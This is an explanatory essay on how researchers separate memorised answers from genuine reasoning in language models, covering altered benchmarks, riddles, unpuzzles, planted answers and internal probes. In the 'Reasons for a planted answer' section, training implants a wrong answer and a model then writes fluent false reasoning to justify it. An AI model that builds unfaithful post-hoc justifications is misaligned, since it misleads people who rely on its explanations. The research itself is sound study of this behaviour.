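Changing the numbers in a problem works better for mathematics than for history or law. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) uses a method that works for almost any multiple-choice question. It replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model that had only learned to associate the question with the old option would no longer find that option on the list.

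Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% across 16 models. These are relative drops, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. An earlier report on the work, *None of the Others* (2025), gives the scores for each model, including these on the English version of MMLU:

| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
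| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, had the smallest drops of the 16. Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the large drops to memorisation, but GPT-3.5's score of 9% means it was also avoiding the new option, "none of the others". A model that had lost all use of its memory should still score about 25% by guessing at random among the four options. The researchers suggest that models may have learned not to choose "none of the others" because it appears often in tests but is rarely correct.

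A model can also pass the test by recalling the answer. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the model may recall Canberra, find that it isn't among the options and choose "None of the other answers". The test therefore distinguishes a model that recognises a familiar option from one that can produce or check an answer, but it doesn't distinguish recall from computation in general.

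### How much of a drop comes from memory?

Any change to a problem can make it harder, more ambiguous or more awkward to read. An evaluator can estimate this effect by making the same change to similar problems that the model hasn't seen. Suppose she has 200 problems the model has seen and 200 it hasn't, all of the same type and difficulty, and she changes the numbers in all of them.

| Problems | Original version | Changed version | Drop |
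|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| Unexposed | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The model loses 10 points even on problems it can't have memorised, so she shouldn't blame memory for all 18 points on the exposed ones. The extra drop is

(90 − 72) − (80 − 70) = 8 points.

If the change lowers scores by the same amount in both groups, exposure raised the original score by about 8 points. If she had looked only at the exposed problems, she would have overestimated the effect of memory.

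Eight points could still be luck. Suppose that in the exposed group, the change turned 22% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, and that in the unexposed group, the figures were 14% and 4%. The variances of the changes are then 0.26 − 0.18² ≈ 0.228 and 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17. With *n* problems in each group, the standard error of the extra drop is

√((0.228 + 0.17)/*n*).

With 200 problems per group, the standard error is about 4.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the evaluator can't rule out that exposure made no difference. With 1,000 per group, the standard error is 2 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 12.

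Exposure to a benchmark can teach a model a narrow method that may fail when a problem changes, so even a reliable extra drop in performance doesn't have to come from stored answers. Olmo 3 apparently learned such a method when Spiesberger and colleagues trained it on half of a benchmark.

*None of the Others* compares MMLU with 950 university-entrance questions in Spanish that had never been public. Replacing the right option reduced accuracy by an average of 56.9% on MMLU and 49.8% on the private questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues took the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of contamination. In percentage points, however, the average drops were 35.6 and 31.4, a difference of only 4.2, so most of the drop on MMLU must have had some other cause.

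Even the 4.2-point difference may not come from exposure, because the two sets differ in subject and difficulty. If models had memorised the wording of MMLU, they should also have lost less on a Spanish translation than on the original, but they lost slightly more (58.4%). A model can also answer a private question from memory if the question is about a well-known fact, so this comparison can detect only memory of the test questions themselves.

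Well-matched problems are hard to find, but *HUBBLE*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, offers a way around this. They trained pairs of models in the same way, except that they added certain texts, including test sets, to one model's training data. If an evaluator gives both models the same original and changed problems, the problems can't explain why one model's performance drops more than the other's.

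### New rules and a case between recall and reasoning

Wu and colleagues popularised tests with altered rules in 2023. Their "counterfactual tasks" included unusual versions of programming and chess problems. Golsefid cites the study as evidence that models often recite familiar procedures. Later collections use the same idea. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs ordinary sums with sums in other bases, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8. In physics, *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems that require a model to derive a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions.

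A model that fails under a new rule may have been recalling answers, or it may know a good method that doesn't fit the new rule. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that the choice between recall and reasoning is too crude. They add reduction, which means recognising a new problem as a version of a known one and solving it that way. Memorisation is then the special case in which the two problems are the same.

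They tested this with the Muddy Children puzzle. Several children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks them all at once whether they know if their own is muddy. Suppose two children are muddy. In the first round, each of them sees one muddy child and can't tell whether she is muddy herself. If she were clean, the other muddy child would have seen no mud and known immediately that her own forehead was muddy. Neither knew, so in the second round both realise that they are muddy. In general, if *k* children are muddy, those children work it out in round *k*. Someone who remembers this rule can solve the puzzle just by counting the muddy children.

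Gabay and colleagues built a three-rung "reduction ladder" that starts with the familiar muddy children puzzle and moves further from it with each rung. The first rung always has ten children, but the number who are muddy, the number the father announces and the round vary. The second replaces the children with gymnasts who know whether the others have reached an Olympic final but not whether they themselves have. On the third, each gymnast knows the results of only some of the others, and the announcement gives a maximum number of finalists instead of a minimum. Gabay and colleagues also read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains of thought from each rung and counted how many treated the problem as a version of a known puzzle.

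| Rung | Puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy | Reasoning by reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 1,320 | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts | 1,320 | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts with partial information | 374 | 66.8% | 15% |

Gemini did almost as well when the story was changed to gymnasts, so its memory wasn't tied to the original story. On the third rung, it stopped mentioning the familiar puzzle and tried to work through the possibilities, but made many more mistakes. Gabay and colleagues conclude that it had relied on reduction to the familiar puzzle and was much worse at reasoning directly about what each person knows.

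Reduction is a useful idea, but the third rung is also much harder. With ten gymnasts and at most two finalists, there are 56 possible sets of finalists. The solver has to use a ten-by-ten grid of who knows whose result to track which sets each gymnast can rule out, and no simple counting rule gives the answer. Even a person who never used reduction would make more mistakes there. The counts of reasoning by reduction also depend on the chains of thought being faithful, and Gabay and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be.

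Reducing a new problem to a familiar one usually counts as computation, because the model still derives the answer from the new problem's details. A model that recognizes a puzzle about gymnasts as a version of the muddy children puzzle, then applies the known rule to the new numbers, is using a stored method to compute the answer. It would be retrieving only if it gave the old puzzle's answer without checking that the numbers matched.

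### Problems with no stored answer

If nobody has solved a problem before, a model can't have stored its answer. A different paper with the same title, *Beyond Memorization* (2026), compares published and new problems about finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. A typical task is to design one that accepts only strings with an even number of 1s. Models solved 84–90% of 90 published problems but only about 21–59% of 180 new ones when asked directly, although they answered every factual question about automata correctly. The paper attributes the gap mainly to memorisation. The new problems may also have been harder, but the models still solved a fair number of them without stored answers.

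The best current models do far better on much harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day, and the answers are numbers or short lists of numbers that are hard to guess. The models could write and run code. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 out of 50 right. Without it, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.

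Contributors often made these problems by altering a calculation from one of their own papers, so many of them resemble the changed problems above but are much harder. For example, one paper studied a kind of black hole in five dimensions, and the new problem asked for the corresponding result in four. GPT-6 Astra adapted the published formulas correctly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found or recalled them and used them unchanged, as one would expect from a model that relies too much on memory.

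Memory still helped, because many problems need detailed formulas from the literature. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of these problems without looking anything up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that it has memorised large parts of that literature. It recalls the formulas much as someone multiplying 47 by 23 recalls 7 × 3, but it can't have found the final answers in published papers.

Chandra and colleagues accept that some answers could have leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions. But their grading is good evidence that leaks don't explain the model's success in general. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the contributors had made mistakes and the model was right. A model that had memorised the contributors' answers would have repeated their mistakes.

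Long-open problems in mathematics are even stronger evidence, because nobody had an answer that could leak. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's proof shows that a solution can blow up in finite time. Another is the "dying percolation conjecture", about whether a random network has an infinite connected cluster at the exact point where one is about to form. Some of the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise, so they probably didn't supply the key ideas. The agents surely drew on known techniques, but they had to combine them into new proofs.

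So some language models can compute at a very high level. But an evaluator can't infer from this how one of them answered a particular question from MMLU or GSM8K, because a model that can compute an answer may still recall it, and it is most likely to have stored the answers to questions on well-known tests. The agents working on the physicists' problems and the open conjectures also had time to write long chains of reasoning and, in the physics tests, to run code. A model that answers a familiar question at once may be using a quite different process.

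## What happens when the remembered answer and the correct answer differ?

Adults are slow to reject 3 × 4 = 7. They know it is wrong, but 7 is the answer to 3 + 4 and seems to come to mind whether they want it or not. Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) describe their 1986 experiment, in which people also took longer to reject 3 + 4 = 12 than 3 + 4 = 11. If people had worked out 7 and compared it with the answer shown, 12 should have been no harder to reject than 11. When people have to produce an answer, they sometimes give the product of two numbers instead of their sum.

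People can recall the answer to a sum even when they haven't been asked to add. In *Cognitive Arithmetic*, LeFevre and Bisanz (1987) showed people a pair of numbers, such as 5 + 1, then a single number, and asked whether it had been one of the pair. Eleven-year-olds and adults took longer to say no to 6, the sum, than to 3. In 1988, LeFevre, Bisanz and Mrkonjic found the same delay in adults who saw 5 and 3, then 8.

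A delay shows that a memory is active, but not that the memory would have supplied the answer. Zbrodoff and Logan point out that people may judge an equation as a whole, without first producing the true answer. In that case, 3 + 4 = 12 might be hard to reject just because the three numbers look familiar together.

Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones. Someone who says that 3 + 4 is 8 has probably miscounted by one, while someone who says 12 has probably recalled the product. The same applies to a language model that has seen the puzzle about 23 boxes of 47 pens. Suppose an evaluator changes it to 24 boxes, which makes the correct answer 1,128. If the model outputs 1,118, it probably made an arithmetic error, but if it outputs 1,081, it probably recalled the old answer. A test that reports only accuracy on altered problems doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

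A wrong answer that matches the remembered one is stronger evidence of recall when the model could have given many other wrong answers. A model is very unlikely to reach 1,081 through a random slip. But on a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, a model that guesses wrongly will pick the old answer a third of the time.

Logan held that people come to rely on memory only after consistent practice, because a stored answer is useful only if the problem's answer stays the same. An interference test deliberately breaks that consistency by presenting a problem that looks like the old one but has a different answer.

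### Interference from a second task

Psychologists have also tried disrupting the calculation instead of choosing problems where the remembered answer is wrong. In *Counting on working memory in simple arithmetic* (Hecht, 2002), people checked sums such as 3 + 4 = 8 while quickly repeating a letter or making up random letters. This slowed them down when they counted but not when they retrieved the answer. Counting requires keeping track of one's place, which uses some of the same working memory as saying letters aloud.

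Strayer (1989), in *A comparison of process and memory-based theories of automaticity*, followed the change over practice. His participants memorised a short list of items, then saw one item and decided whether it had been on the list. Between these steps, he sometimes gave them another task that stopped them from rehearsing the list. When the same items always called for the same response, the effects of list length and of the interruption shrank with practice at about the same time. Both changes make sense if participants had switched from searching the list to recalling the response.

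Later work with children and young adults, however, found that both groups used working memory for arithmetic whichever strategy they chose, though counting generally needs more of it. Using a second task is also hard to adapt to language models, because they don't have to rehearse a prompt to keep it available. A misleading memory is much easier to set up, because models have been trained on so many famous puzzles.

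### Riddles without the trick

In one old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The explanation is that Sunday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The paper uses 30 such pairs, each with a real riddle and a version that keeps most of the wording but removes the trick.

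Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all 60 items ten times each. They had to give one answer and explain it in a sentence. Extended reasoning was off, so the results are weak evidence of what these models do when they can think at length before answering. The researchers also gave 100 adults six items each, which they answered on paper.

| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
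|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The researchers left out eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but they did not filter the models' answers this way. The human score on the real riddles therefore mostly reflects people solving them for the first time.

Models and people also made different mistakes. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to the trick-free versions. People looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers to these versions, right or wrong. Their typical mistake was to take a real riddle literally, which accounted for 57.6% of their errors on those riddles.

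A model can look for a trick without recalling one, though. It might invent a new pun instead of repeating the old answer, and would then be applying a stored method, searching for wordplay, to a question that doesn't need it. Fascendini and colleagues also accepted as correct a few trick answers that still fit the new wording, such as that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. Some of the models' correct answers may therefore have come from the old riddle too.

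A separate memory test gives better evidence. The researchers showed each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and all nine models completed the riddle about what speaks without a mouth (an echo). The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the version without the trick.

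Fascendini and colleagues found that when a model reproduced a riddle one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the riddle were 1.43 times as high and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A model that would otherwise solve half of each would then solve about 59% of the riddles and 43% of the altered versions. If the models that remembered more were simply better at riddles, they should have done better on both.

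A model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the most near-exact completions of the nine models, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered versions right and Claude got 34.6%.

### Estimating how often memory wins

In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation, a way to estimate how much two processes each contribute to a person's responses. He compared a condition where both processes lead to the same response with one where they lead to different responses. The riddle study makes the same kind of comparison, since memory gives the right answer to a real riddle and the wrong answer to its altered version.

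Suppose memory supplies the answer with probability *R*. When it doesn't, the model computes an answer, which is right with probability *C*. Then:

- accuracy on the real riddles = *R* + (1 − *R*)*C*
- accuracy with the trick removed = (1 − *R*)*C*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *R*. For the nine models together, *R* = 0.849 − 0.507 = 0.34. Dividing 0.507 by 1 − *R* gives *C* = 0.77. On this account, the models recall about a third of the answers and get about three quarters of the rest right.

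| | Real riddles | Trick removed | *R* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | −0.30 | 0.62 |

By this estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 is better than Claude Haiku 4.5 at working out the altered riddles, but it looks much worse because it recalls the original riddles' answers far more often.

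These estimates rest on three assumptions. The remembered answer must always be right for the real riddle and wrong for the altered one, but the scoring sometimes violated this assumption. The model must also rely on memory equally often in both versions. If the altered wording triggers recall less often, 0.34 is a weighted average of the two rates. Finally, the two versions must be equally hard when the model computes its answer.

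This last assumption is false, at least for people, because the human figures give *R* = −0.30 and a probability cannot be negative. People did worse on the real riddles because these are harder to solve from scratch than questions with no trick.

If the real riddles are harder for models too, the simple subtraction underestimates how often the models recall answers. We can't find *R* exactly without knowing how much harder the real riddles are, but we can bound it. *R* is at least 0.34 if the real riddles are at least as hard as the altered ones. It is at most 0.49, because 1 − *R* would have to be at least 0.507 even if the models solved every altered riddle that they computed. A gap in difficulty as large as the human one, 30 percentage points, would put *R* at (0.342 + 0.30)/1.30, or about 0.49, which is the upper limit.

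Between a third and a half of these answers probably came from memory, or from a habit of looking for tricks that memory triggers. The estimate can't distinguish a recalled answer from one based on a newly invented trick.

### Puzzles made easy

A better experiment would measure how hard the altered problems are when they don't resemble anything famous. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made small changes to 97 well-known logic puzzles so that each became trivial, and called the results "unpuzzles".

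In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, but proving it takes some algebra. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

All ten models scored lower on puzzles the researchers had made easier than on the hard originals, so added difficulty can't explain the drop. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The models that reason before answering generally dropped less, with OpenAI's o3 falling from 87.6% to 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%.

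The researchers then rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting but the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models tested on the rewritten versions did better than on the unpuzzles, which suggests that the simplified logic wasn't why they had failed the unpuzzles.

The reworded versions allow a different estimate of *R*. If rewording hides the famous puzzle, accuracy on the reworded version gives *C* directly. Accuracy on the unpuzzle is still (1 − *R*)*C*, so *R* = 1 − (unpuzzle accuracy / reworded accuracy).

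| Model | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle | Estimated *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 52% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 66% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI o1 | 50% | 59% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 73% | 0.08 |
| OpenAI o3 | 75% | 80% | 0.06 |

This calculation assumes that the rewording changed only the resemblance to the puzzle, but not that the original puzzle and the unpuzzle are equally hard. That assumption is uncertain because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the first drafts of the new versions and may have made them clearer. The sample is also small, so for o3 the difference between 75% and 80% is about three problems.

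The best evidence of recall comes from the models' written solutions. Malek and colleagues had four people check these for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. Of the 39 unpuzzles that o1 got wrong, 32 solutions contained such material, and 22 were almost exactly the solution to the original. Of the 36 that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, 20 solutions were almost exactly the original one. A model is unlikely to give the original puzzle's solution to an unpuzzle without recalling that puzzle.

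A remembered solution can also affect the reasoning without making the answer wrong. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered yes but used the algebra from the original proof. Its response showed only that the algebra no longer ruled out a single colour, and did not mention that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed this gap in the reasoning.

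*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in accuracy with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Models solved almost all of the originals, but o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Because o3 and GPT-4o are different models, the gap between them could have causes other than thinking, though the paper treats it as a comparison between thinking and not thinking.

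Their results are also less clearly about recall than the title implies. The researchers sorted mistakes into types such as "unsupported assumption" and "insufficient evidence", which describe what is wrong with the logic, not whether the mistake came from the original puzzle. Accuracy did rise by 5 to 10 percentage points when they told five small open models, among other things, not to assume missing information or use outside knowledge. This suggests that the models could have done better with the abilities they had.

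### Does it help to reason first?

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off is the fairest way to find out whether reasoning keeps it from giving a remembered answer that is wrong. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, did this with eight models on 50 textbook probability problems and 20 problems chosen because the obvious answer is wrong. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook problems and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. Reasoning made little difference on the textbook problems but helped a lot on the counterintuitive ones, where every model except Mistral Large 3 improved. The best score on the counterintuitive problems was 84%, from ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking.

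The counterintuitive problems are harder, so the gap between 96% and 59% doesn't measure memory. But one of them, the Monty Hall problem, is a good interference test. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three.

Avena and colleagues changed the Monty Hall problem so that the contestant should stay rather than switch. Two sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants the car less than one of the sheep, which is worth a fortune. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If she had picked the car, he would have shown the ordinary one only half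 the time. She is therefore twice as likely to have the valuable sheep as the car.

Several models answered that she should switch, as we would expect if they were recalling the answer. But the question offered only three choices (switch, stay, or no difference), so a model that picked a wrong answer at random would also answer "switch" half the time. The paper doesn't report how many models made the mistake or whether they had reasoning turned on, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

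Together with the unpuzzle results, these results suggest that reasoning can help a model detect what has changed, but doesn't always. The models in both studies are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

### Planting a wrong answer

With famous puzzles, researchers have to guess what a model has memorized. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, avoided this by training models to memorize specific answers. They used open reasoning models and multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. For each question, they trained the model further to give the wrong option to which it had assigned the highest probability. The training data contained only the question and the wrong answer, with no reasoning. Then they asked the question again and let the model reason as usual.

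They also interfered with the written reasoning by adding a misleading hint to the end of the model's original chain of thought, such as a claim that a reliable expert favours option B. The model then continued from there. In a final set of tests, they combined the planted answer with the hint. The two sometimes pointed to the same wrong option and sometimes to competing ones.

Both kinds of interference changed some answers in every model and subject. They worked better together when they pointed to the same option. When they pointed to different options, some answers followed the hint and others followed the planted memory. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and retrieval operate at the same time and jointly determine the answer. This resembles Logan's race, but the experiment can't distinguish a race from Rickard's account, in which people use one strategy at a time. A model that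 relied on memory for some questions and reasoning for others would produce the same totals.

The models resisted both planted answers and hints better in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and larger models resisted both better than smaller ones. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's output, gave in more often than models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The two groups also differ in other ways, so it is more useful to give a distilled model reinforcement learning and compare it with the original. Wang and colleagues did this with two models, using mathematics questions, and then tested them with a planted answer and a hint that conflicted.

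| Model | Followed the hint | Gave the planted answer | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, distilled | 37.8% | 38.1% | 24.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 47.9% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, distilled | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 23.1% | 41.3% |

As expected, the Llama model resisted both kinds of interference better after the extra training. The Qwen model became much less likely to follow the hint, but it gave the planted answer almost four times as often. This is partly because the model had followed the hint so often before the training that it rarely gave any other answer. But the planted answer's share also rose among answers that didn't follow the hint, from 25% to 36%. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't make this model rely less on memory in any simple sense.

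Wang and colleagues also tried to weaken memory during training. Their method, FARL, alternates reinforcement learning with steps that make the model forget memorised answers, so that it can't earn a reward just by recalling them. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, FARL reduced how often the model gave the planted answer, from 26.2% to 23.4% for Llama and from 23.1% to 20.1% for Qwen. Accuracy outside mathematics rose by about one percentage point in both models. These gains are small but in the expected direction.

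### Reasons for a planted answer

Some models generated arguments for the planted answer. R1-Qwen-7B originally answered correctly that the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy, takes place in the mitochondrial matrix. After the researchers planted a different option, it generated several paragraphs about mitochondria and ended with the answer that the cycle takes place in the space between the membranes. The training had included no reasoning, so the model must have generated these arguments itself.

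Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation. They found it more often in distilled models than in those trained by reinforcement learning, and more often in small models than in large ones. But they measured it as a share of all questions, so a model that rarely gives the planted answer must have a low rate. Suppose one model gives the planted answer on 40% of all questions and supports it with reasoning on 30%, while another gives it on 10% and supports it on 8%. The first has the higher rate, but the second is slightly more likely to support the planted answer when it gives that answer (80% against 75%).

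The measure also doesn't show that the model selected the answer before it wrote the argument. The training might have changed the information the model stores about mitochondria, and the false reasoning might then have led it to the answer. The answer would still be an effect of the planted memory, but the written steps would have helped produce it.

### How natural is a planted memory?

A planted answer is a fairly artificial memory, because the model learns it in eight passes over a bare question and answer. By contrast, the model may have learned where the Krebs cycle takes place from thousands of textbooks, articles and exam questions that support each other. Natural memories may therefore be harder to override than planted ones, or easier to check against other things the model has learned.

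The original correct answer may also remain in memory and compete with the planted one. When the model gives the correct answer, it could be reasoning well or just recalling that answer more strongly. This matters for the finding about large models, which probably have better memories as well as better reasoning.

The hint has the same problem. Wang and colleagues take resistance to it as a sign that a model trusts its reasoning, but a model that had recalled the answer and ignored its written reasoning would resist the hint too. The hint also tests whether the model defers to authority, since a claim about what an expert thinks isn't really a step in the reasoning. Avena and colleagues ran a similar test by adding a user's mistaken opinion to their probability problems. When the opinion came with a plausible wrong argument written by another model, accuracy fell by 34% relative to the original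 score, and reasoning didn't clearly reduce the drop.

A simpler objection is that the planted option was already the model's second choice, so the model might sometimes pick it on a second attempt without any planting. Training a copy of the model on the same questions with their correct answers, then counting how often it chose the planted option, would show how much the planting added.

### Competing answers in the same prompt

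Interference can also happen among things a model has just read. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models long lists that repeatedly changed the value of each of 46 categories. "Visual art" might start as impressionism, change to baroque, and then change many more times. They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

With three values per category, the models got about 94% of both the first and the latest values right. With 300, they got 24.6% of the first values right but only about 3% of the latest ones. Every model was better overall at recalling the first value than the latest. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, where new information disrupts their memory of the old. Reasoning models did particularly well on first values, but not on the latest ones. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models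 on first values and 35th on the latest.

When a model failed to give the latest value, it gave another value from the same category 56.1% of the time and no value 42.5% of the time. It almost never gave a value that wasn't on the list.

These lists test a different kind of memory from the riddle and puzzle studies. A model stores a famous riddle in its weights during training, and the prompt doesn't change what is stored there. The values in these lists appear only in the prompt. A model that gives an old value has mixed up the order of values that are still in its prompt, and this error doesn't show whether it recalls or computes its answers to ordinary questions.

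An evaluator can easily confuse what a model remembers from training with what it remembers from the conversation. Suppose she asks about 23 boxes of 47 pens and then, in the same conversation, about 24 boxes. If the model still answers 1,081, that number might come from its training or from its previous reply. To test what it remembers from training, she should ask each question in a new conversation.

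## Can recall and computation be told apart inside the model?

A wrong answer can reveal recall, as when a model says that 24 boxes of 47 pens hold 1,081 pens, which is the total for 23 boxes, but a correct answer to an ordinary question reveals much less. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also study the model itself. They have recorded hidden states as a model answers, looking for a pattern that separates recall from reasoning. They have also switched off components, or removed the weights that store memorised text, to see which answers go wrong.

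### A direction for reasoning

A hidden state is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that leads from questions that need memory to questions that need reasoning. They ran a model on both kinds of question, recorded its hidden state at the last token of each question, and subtracted one average from the other:

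*r* = (average state for reasoning questions) − (average state for memory questions)

If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), *r* would be (4, 0). Only the first number would then separate the two kinds of question.

The reasoning questions included GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and the memory questions included PopQA's factual questions. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed, and Hong and colleagues split the questions at the middle of the scale. In each of four open models, a single direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and in English and Chinese.

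They then steered the models by adding a multiple of *r* to the hidden states as the models answered, pushing towards reasoning on the reasoning questions and towards memory on the memory questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
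| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

The direction therefore affects the answers, but the gains are small outside MMLU-Pro. The researchers also used each question's label to choose which way to steer, so the steering gave the model a hint about the type of question. Steering along random directions, tuned just as carefully, would show how much of the gain is specific to this direction.

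Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They picked 184 questions that Llama 3 had gotten wrong and whose hidden states were on the unexpected side of the boundary. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0% to 21%. But accuracy that starts at zero can't fall, and almost anything that changed the answers would have corrected a few.

In their most relevant test, Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning. Accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself, where a slight push raised accuracy a little. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly remembered it. This result links the direction to a transfer test, not only to GPT-4o's labels. However, GSM-Symbolic problems tend to have larger numbers, so any disturbance to the models might have lowered accuracy more on them.

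Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gives a reason to doubt that such a direction represents reasoning. He compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One direction sorted 99.75% of them correctly, but a classifier given only the words of the questions sorted 96% correctly. A direction that only identified mathematics problems would therefore do about as well as one that represented reasoning. Hong and colleagues' direction works across many subjects, which partly answers this objection, but GPT-4o's ratings of the questions were also based on their wording.

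Nabi also examined a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. He found the best direction again and measured the cosine between it and the old one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged 0.45 across layers and was only 0.17 in one middle layer. The new direction still sorted 99.5% of the questions correctly. An evaluator who finds a direction in one version of a model should recompute it after further training, at least if larger models behave like this one.

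Both studies recorded hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had answered. The direction shows what kind of question the model has read, but it may not show how the model gets the answer. For example, "What is 7 × 8?" is a mathematics question, but a model has probably memorised the answer.

### Switching components off

To show that two abilities are separate, neuropsychologists typically look for one patient who has lost the first but kept the second, and another with the opposite problem. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They identified the layers, neurons and attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that responded differently to recall and reasoning prompts, then disabled each set in turn.

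Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy on recall by 15% and on reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy on reasoning by 14% and on recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components lowered both by 2%.

We would expect these results if recall and reasoning were partly separate, but they come from only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. Some prompts also fail to separate the two abilities. For example, one recall prompt asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks what continent Paris is in. A model could answer from memory or by copying the only continent named in the prompt.

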